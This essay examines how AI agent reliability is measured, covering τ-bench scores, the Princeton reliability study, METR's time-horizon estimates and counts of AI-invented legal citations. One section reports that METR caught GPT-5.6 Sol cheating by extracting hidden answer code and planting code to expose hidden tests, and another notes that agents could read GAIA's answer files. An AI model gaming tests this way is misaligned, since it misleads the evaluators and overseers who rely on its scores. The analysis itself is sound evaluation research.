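In *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models available in 2024, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Flaws in the benchmark probably explain part of the low airline score. A later audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

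*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 507 tasks in the style of τ-bench. The tasks cover retail, travel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and an attempt counted as a success only if the final records had no wrong, missing or extra changes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. An even agent with the same average would have done so on only 0.03% of them, so Opus 5 is much closer to the split agent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was not far behind on average, at 57.4%, but solved only 17.6% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. A task solved on all 20 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

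Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, is more like the even agent. It averaged 51.7%, solving 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. On nearly four tasks in five, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The 89% would be little use to a company, because Li and colleagues restored the original records before each attempt, which a company can't do after a run of wrong refunds.

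About 80% of failed attempts, averaged across the models, involved trouble with tools. Agents didn't recover from an error or a failed lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent's changes to the records went through but left them in the wrong state. Many failed attempts ended without any visible problem, so a company that checked only for error messages would miss them.

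Success also depended a lot on the type of request. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at the retail tasks but only 8% of attempts at the car-insurance tasks. An insurer could not have reliably predicted its own results from a shop's good experience with that model.

An agent's consistency can be difficult to measure as well. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24 tasks were solved at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of those were solved every time. One Claude Sonnet agent had mixed results on 25% of 87 tasks in one round, and on 46% of 50 tasks from the same set in a separate round with the same settings. At the first round's rate, a random 50 tasks would have included about 13 with mixed results, but the second round had 23.

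### The Princeton study

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to measure these things. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had verified. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps.

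Besides repeating each task five times, they varied the conditions in three ways:

- They rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and missing words of real users.
- They made tools time out or return errors.
- They renamed data fields and changed the format of dates, without changing what the data meant.

After each task, the agent also rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. From all this, the study calculates twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, in four groups.

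| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool errors, relative to normal accuracy |
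| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
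| | Harm | How mild the violations were when they occurred |

The composite score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

Newer models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration also improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench.

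Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence was almost no help in identifying their failures. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, whose ratings helped modestly. With the other agents, a company that had people review only the low-confidence cases would miss many mistakes.

Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run, but in a different order.

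Most models scored near-perfectly at handling tool errors and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. A booking system allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does less damage there than in an open-ended web search.

The high scores for tool errors may reflect the test's design more than the agents' ability. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time, so an agent would have met an error in only about 2% of its calls.

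Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do. They used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each benchmark, and another could change the results. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Agents may be less consistent at the settings that make them most accurate.

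GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken any rules, and how seriously. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that nobody had properly established how reliable these judgments were. The reviewer also criticized the use of equal weights, since a bank would care far more about a harmful error than about a fluctuating computing bill.

### A corrected formula

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, describes a mistake in the original calculation of outcome consistency. The old formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page still gave in March 2026, divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate. But it calculated the two quantities in slightly different ways, so the ratio was above 1 whenever the runs had different outcomes. This made the score negative, and the software set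 it to zero. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in three.

Under the corrected formula, $(2p-1)^2$, an agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Under the old formula, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% across models. Because the formula changed, the tracker's current scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87, are not evidence of progress.

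The Princeton group also found that agents could cheat on GAIA, because the correct answers were in a file they could open and copies were available online. The group blocked access to both for the final version. In that version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

### Are the scores independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve measures as "independent of raw accuracy". For outcome consistency, this is true only within limits. If $a$ is an agent's average success rate and $v$ is the variance of its success rates across tasks, then

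$$\text{average of }(2p-1)^2 = (2a-1)^2 + 4v$$

The variance can't be negative, so outcome consistency can't fall below $(2a-1)^2$. The even agent is at this minimum, while the split agent always scores 1.

| Average success | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent that succeeds half the time can have any score from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds 99% of the time has to score at least 0.96. Scores are also high at the other end, where agents nearly always fail. The tracker's figures fit this pattern. Outcome consistency is 0.80 for an agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3% and 0.87 for one with 79.0%. (Using only five runs also pushes the scores up. An agent with a 60% chance on every task should score 0.04, but over five runs it would average about 0.23.)

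In the middle of the range, outcome consistency adds information that accuracy doesn't provide. Li and colleagues report standard errors that can be used to estimate how much each model's success rate varied between tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had almost the same average success, at 58.3% and 57.4%, but these estimates put their outcome consistency at roughly 0.86 and 0.51. Astra mostly succeeds or fails on the same tasks each time, so its result on a given task is much easier to predict than Kimi K3's.

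The composite score has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy across the tracker's 15 agents, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. About three-quarters of the connection comes from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy by construction. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. So a more accurate agent can get a better "reliability" score without being any better at predicting when it will fail.

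### Does reliability lag behind capability?

In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents' reliability lags behind their capability, and that this will limit their use until developers work on reliability directly. They use "accuracy" for how often an agent fails and "reliability" for what its failures are like. In the ordinary engineering sense, though, an agent that fails less often on the same work has become more reliable, whatever its consistency score.

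The size of the lag also depends on how one measures it. The tracker's least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and a composite score of 0.69. The agent with the best composite score has 74.6% accuracy and scores 0.87. Accuracy is 58 points higher and the composite only 18. But the composite had much less room to rise, since even weak agents score above 0.8 for robustness. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall disappears. The failure rate drops from 83% to 25%, a cut of 70%, while the composite's distance from a perfect score drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a cut of 58%. That is still a lag, but a much smaller one. (This compares a weak agent with a strong one. It doesn't measure progress over time.)

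Rabanser and colleagues have their own reason to compare proportions. They expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, so they don't believe the straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

Outcome consistency, which measures how often repeated runs agree, supports their view better than the composite does. Two agents on the tracker score 0.69 on it, although one has 46.7% accuracy and the other has 66.5%.

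Consistency matters even between two agents with the same accuracy. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find the cause or keep it away from those tasks, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so this distinction would disappear if models became capable enough. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with 100% accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice. They argue that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

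The point about equally accurate agents is right, and Astra and Kimi K3 are a good example. The point about harder benchmarks is weaker, because an airline's refund requests don't become harder when researchers write a new test. On a fixed job like that, outcome consistency could become nearly redundant well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 99% accuracy, the consistency score can only vary between 0.96 and 1.

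Even then, the remaining failures would matter if the agent were widely used, and knowing which requests they affected would help a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues think that unpredictable failures stop being a problem in high-stakes work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

Their own study is far too small to test this. It ran each of 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs per agent. Even if all of them had succeeded and repeated runs counted as independent trials, the failure rate could still have been about 2%, by the rule of three. Showing that it is no higher than 0.001% would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

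Engineers can calculate a probability of failure only if they have agreed on what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand occurs and what conditions the system will work under. Rabanser and colleagues did not report one because, they argue, nobody has settled these things for AI agents. That is fair for a general assistant that might face any website or instruction, but an airline's booking agent has a much narrower job. The airline has records of what its customers ask for and can work out what the database should look like after each request. It could test an agent on a few thousand past requests, mixed in the proportions customers actually make them, and report the failure rate per request.

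For people who also want the other measures, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the Princeton measures but proposes keeping them separate instead of combining them into one score, so an agent can't make up for wrong refunds by handling renamed data fields well. It also asks testers to set a minimum result for approval before they run any tests.

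## Long software tasks: success rates as tasks grow longer

An airline can report one failure rate per request because most requests involve a similar amount of work. Software jobs vary far more. One might take a programmer two minutes and another two weeks. AI agents fail more often at the long jobs, so an overall success rate depends heavily on which jobs the testers picked. METR, which ran the trial of programmers' speed, instead reports the length of task at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and called it the time horizon.

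### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as each task's length. If a task has no usable times, an expert estimates its length. Each agent attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

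METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's results. The predicted success rate falls as the logarithm of task length rises:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which $p(t)$ equals 0.8, or $h\times(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. It is close to the 50% horizon when the curve is steep and much shorter when the curve is shallow.

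A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

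### Compounding errors and half-lives

Long tasks have more steps, and each step is a chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and steps are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To get all 100 right 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time, so its failure rate per step would have to fall a hundredfold. These figures apply only if every mistake is fatal. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can do much better.

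Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a model of METR's results. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, provided it hasn't failed already. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, the 50% horizon $T_{50}$. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

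The success rate on a task of length $t$ is therefore $0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $r$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at that rate:

$$T_r = T_{50}\times\frac{\ln r}{\ln 0.5}$$

In METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula makes its other horizons much shorter:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Prediction for Opus 4.5 |
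|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 15% | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 25 seconds |

Ord judged that his model fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, though it has only one number to estimate for each agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent he looked at, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the formula predicts 19, a difference well within the margin of error.

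The 80% horizons of later models have fallen much further below the prediction. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 103 minutes. Soon afterwards, a METR researcher gave METR's 80% figure as 42 minutes, apparently for the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours, so its predicted 80% horizon is nearly 4 hours, but METR's estimate is only a little over an hour.

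### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The half-life formula assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Suppose instead that an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Its hazard is still constant within each task, as Ord assumed. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 70 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, whereas the formula would predict an 80% horizon of 23 minutes from the same 50% horizon. The hard tasks produce many failures even when they are short, while the easy ones keep the average success rate near 50% for hours.

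Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and METR's tasks do seem to vary in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for 83% of the pairs of agent and task, the agent's attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, and attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So some tasks are much harder for a particular agent than others of the same length.

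Researchers disagree about how far this variation lowers the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modeled the variation explicitly and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for one model. For what appears to be the same model, Moss estimated about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random.

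METR researchers replied that their curve already covers both easy and hard tasks, so its 80% horizon should be close to the figure for a random task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans for real differences in difficulty. That seems likely to be part of the explanation, since many of METR's task lengths are rough guesses.

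### Problems with the fitted curve

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which the curve predicts will almost never happen. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower.

In March, METR (2026) tested the effect by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. It fell because the curve could drop more steeply with the easy failures gone. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

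METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure on 3 March. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, raising the 50% horizons of strong models and lowering most 80% horizons. The 42-minute figure predates the correction, but the Opus 4.6 figures came after it, so the mistake can't explain why that model's 80% horizon is so short.

Errors in the human times make the curve shallower too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. It thinks correcting for these errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but it can't rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

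### Recovering from mistakes

Agents may also become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. It adds one number, $\kappa$, to Ord's model:

$$p(t)=0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant. If it is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the early steps will probably survive the later ones. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He took the lower human value as a sign that humans are better at correcting their errors.

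These results persuaded Ord that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A $\kappa$ of 0.6, which he considers typical, would put the 80% horizon at 15% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite, that is 48 minutes, which is much closer to METR's figure of 42 than the 103 from the half-life formula.

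But a good fit doesn't show that the hazard falls within a task. METR records only whether each attempt succeeded, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the ratio is well below a quarter. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises as the task goes on.

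Zhao uses repeated attempts to distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task that is equally hard per minute. If the hazard falls, the second hour is safer than the first, so a single task would have to be longer than two hours to be as hard as succeeding twice at the one-hour task. For the leading models in METR's newer data, a single task typically had to be only about 1.4 hours long to be that hard. None of Zhao's main analyses found a clearly falling hazard for any model, and for the five best models in the older data the hazard appeared to rise.

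This is far from settled. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports having checked it. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and an apparent rise in hazard may only reflect long tasks being harder per minute than short ones. In the newer data, the sign of a rising hazard disappears when only tasks with human timings are counted. Still, the shape of the success curve was the best evidence for recovery, and that evidence is now weak. Variation between tasks and the rigidity of METR's curve are better supported explanations for the short 80% horizons.

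Agents can still recover from mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues list a growing ability to adapt to them among the main reasons that horizons have lengthened. But a new version of an agent can be better at this than the last without its risk of failure falling as a task goes on.

### Are both horizons rising?

Opus 4.6 has the longest horizons that METR's suite can measure with any confidence, at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate and a little over 1 hour for 80%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October, says the chart ended there. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates both horizons to tasks that take a working year, leaves out models with measured horizons above 16 hours.

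Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, and the 80% horizon about every 213 days. With the enlarged suite, the doubling time for the 50% horizon is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

If the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate, models will eventually do long tasks dependably. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is already about as long as the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a year earlier. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability. Under the half-life formula, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, or a little over two years at the rate since 2023. Under METR's own curve for Opus 4.5, the gap would be nearly ten doublings, or three and a half years.

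The 80% trend provides little support independent of the 50% trend, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only four- or fivefold. That could mean that reliability on short tasks is lagging, as Rabanser and colleagues argue for agents in general. The curve itself could also produce the difference, since replacing Opus 4.6's failures on the shortest tasks with successes closed most of the extra gap between the two horizons.

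A tenfold increase in the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was in the middle of this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rates can change the horizon a lot.

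Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, is among those who object that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of dependability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the 80% horizons are growing at a similar rate but are much shorter. Few people would give a 12-hour job to a contractor who fails half the time, especially if it takes several hours to check whether the work was done properly. One of METR's own researchers makes much the same point in a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026). Some tasks, the note says, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures are costly or hard to detect.

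The objection is right about what a company can delegate, but it is a poor reason to ignore the trend. A 50% success rate is the easiest to estimate, and it is already useful when a program can easily check the result, as Lean does for proofs. But we can't infer the failure rate on a particular job from the 50% horizon. Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks. For visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

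### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, which is consistent with the rule of three. It has 228 tasks across all lengths, and repeating them wouldn't add variety.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires that almost none of the tasks be broken. If 2% of them had a faulty scoring program or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would pass only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

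Long tasks are the rarest in METR's set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR has human timings for just 5 of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and some are clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one of the contributor's own tasks, for which METR listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

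A few tasks can therefore change a model's horizon considerably. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, mainly because it did so well on a handful of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. The curve can also miss results in the middle of the range. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because failing every task between two and four hours lowered the curve.

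Even the 50% horizons have wide margins of error. For Opus 4.5, the original 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The enlarged suite narrowed it to about 3 to 12 hours.

The estimated 99% horizon depends mostly on the choice of curve. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. METR's logistic curve passes through both points and gives a 99% horizon of 23 seconds. A Weibull curve through the same points gives 10 seconds. The half-life formula, which uses only the 50% horizon, gives nearly 5 minutes. Ord reports a twentyfold difference between Hamilton's fitted Weibull and logistic curves at 99%, although the logistic fits METR's data only slightly better. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

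### What counts as a success

A time horizon also depends on what the testers accept as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the enlarged suite and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

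METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same attempts by the same model. At the rate of progress since 2023, a 24-fold increase would take about 20 months. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

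Counting cheating as failure is clearly right for someone who needs the work done. Most real jobs have no hidden answer to copy, and a program that passes its tests by trickery still doesn't work. But the rule may understate the model's capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat.

Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts at similar tasks. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, that assumption is far too generous. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

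The usual rule also has a weakness, because undetected cheating still counts as success. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewording them could change a model's measured horizon without changing its programming ability. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

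## Invented citations in court filings: failures without a count of uses

METR could recalculate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three scoring rules because it had a record of every attempt. There is rarely such a record for AI mistakes that make the news. The best-known example in law is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, according to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). His lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and their brief relied on at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

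One case like this proves that ChatGPT can invent precedents and that they can reach a judge. It doesn't show how often this happens, just as one solved problem doesn't give a success rate. Nobody knows how many other briefs lawyers had written with ChatGPT by then, or how many of those were fine.

Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity to keep lawyers from making similar mistakes. When he wrote that in May 2025, Charlotin had found 116 cases.

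### A database of failures

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, had started his database a month earlier. He wanted to know whether hallucinations (false output that an AI model presents as fact) were really an issue in law, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, twenty times as many as 18 months before.

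Counts vary with the inclusion rule. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which also includes suspected and disputed errors, reached 100 UK entries in October. Charlotin had 59 British cases in June, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Of the 1,492 US cases in the October version of Charlotin's database, people representing themselves account for 885 and lawyers for 587, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. People without lawyers may simply use chatbots more, so these counts don't show that they get more fake citations per use. The database can't be used to rank AI tools either. Only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but if half of all AI-assisted filings also used one, the GPT models' rate of fake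 citations would be no worse than average.

### More cases, fewer failures per use

The number of cases in the database is the product of three things:

$$\text{recorded cases}=\text{AI-assisted filings}\times\text{share with invented material}\times\text{share detected and recorded}$$

Nobody knows any of the three. The table uses made-up values to show what can happen when they all change at once.

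| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Share with invented material | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Filings with invented material | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share detected and recorded | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| **Recorded cases** | **50** | **500** | **300** |

In year 2, recorded cases rise tenfold, although the failure rate per filing falls by more than half. In year 3, recorded cases fall by 40%, although the failure rate stays the same and there are 1,000 more bad filings. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would be misled about the failure rate in both years.

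All three factors have probably changed since 2023. More people draft with AI, and the models are different. Judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, and some have software for it, including a citation checker that Charlotin built. He also depends partly on people sending him cases, and more people now know where to send them because he gave four or five interviews a week about the database for six months.

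Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right about the burden on courts, but the number of detected cases, whether small or large, is weak evidence of the failure rate.

Scientific publishing has better counts, because auditors can check the references in every paper, including papers that nobody has complained about. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

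That is a rate, but it is per paper, not per use of AI, so it can rise just because more authors use AI. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not peer-reviewed, that retested 20 models released since mid-2024. The newer models invented references almost never or not at all. Topaz thinks the increase in fabricated references is probably due to more people using language models, including older ones. If the analysis and Topaz are both right, fabricated references have increased even though the newest models almost never produce them.

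Even an audit finds only what its method can detect. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) covers a similar number of references, 111 million, and estimates that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. That is 36 times Topaz's total for more than three years. Yin's sample includes preprints, which may explain part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from how each team identified fakes. Topaz's team counted a reference as fake only if its title was missing from four separate databases.

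### Did the problem peak in 2026?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from Charlotin's numbers. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the problem as accelerating, because the database had 574 US cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for the whole of 2025. Robert describes a decline. The worldwide count was 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. These figures are compatible, because the count can fall during 2026 and still be much higher than in 2025.

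The decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Counts of this size would often differ by 27 by chance, so the drop between the first two quarters means little. The later quarters are probably incomplete, because cases take time to reach the database. If the quarterly figures go by decision date and decisions were spread evenly across the second quarter, about 1,630 of the cases now in the database were decided before 17 May. The database held only 1,455 cases on that day, so roughly 175 were still missing.

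Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but filers may also have become more careful, or the remaining errors may be harder to notice. A judge with a good database can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

### Tests that count every answer

Testers who choose the questions and check every answer can calculate a failure rate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, released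 in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old.

Using the best of several GPT-4o versions for comparison slightly exaggerates the later rise, but a fivefold difference is too big to dismiss for that reason. The choice of prompts matters more. Liu and colleagues asked for documents like those that courts had already flagged for fake citations, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary legal drafting, but they exclude real cases cited for claims those cases don't support.

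These failure rates are per citation, but a lawyer files a whole document. The documents in this experiment averaged about 11 citations. If errors were independent, a rate of 6.57% would put at least one invented citation in 53% of documents with 11 citations, and a rate of 1.23% would put at least one in 13%. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both shares lower.

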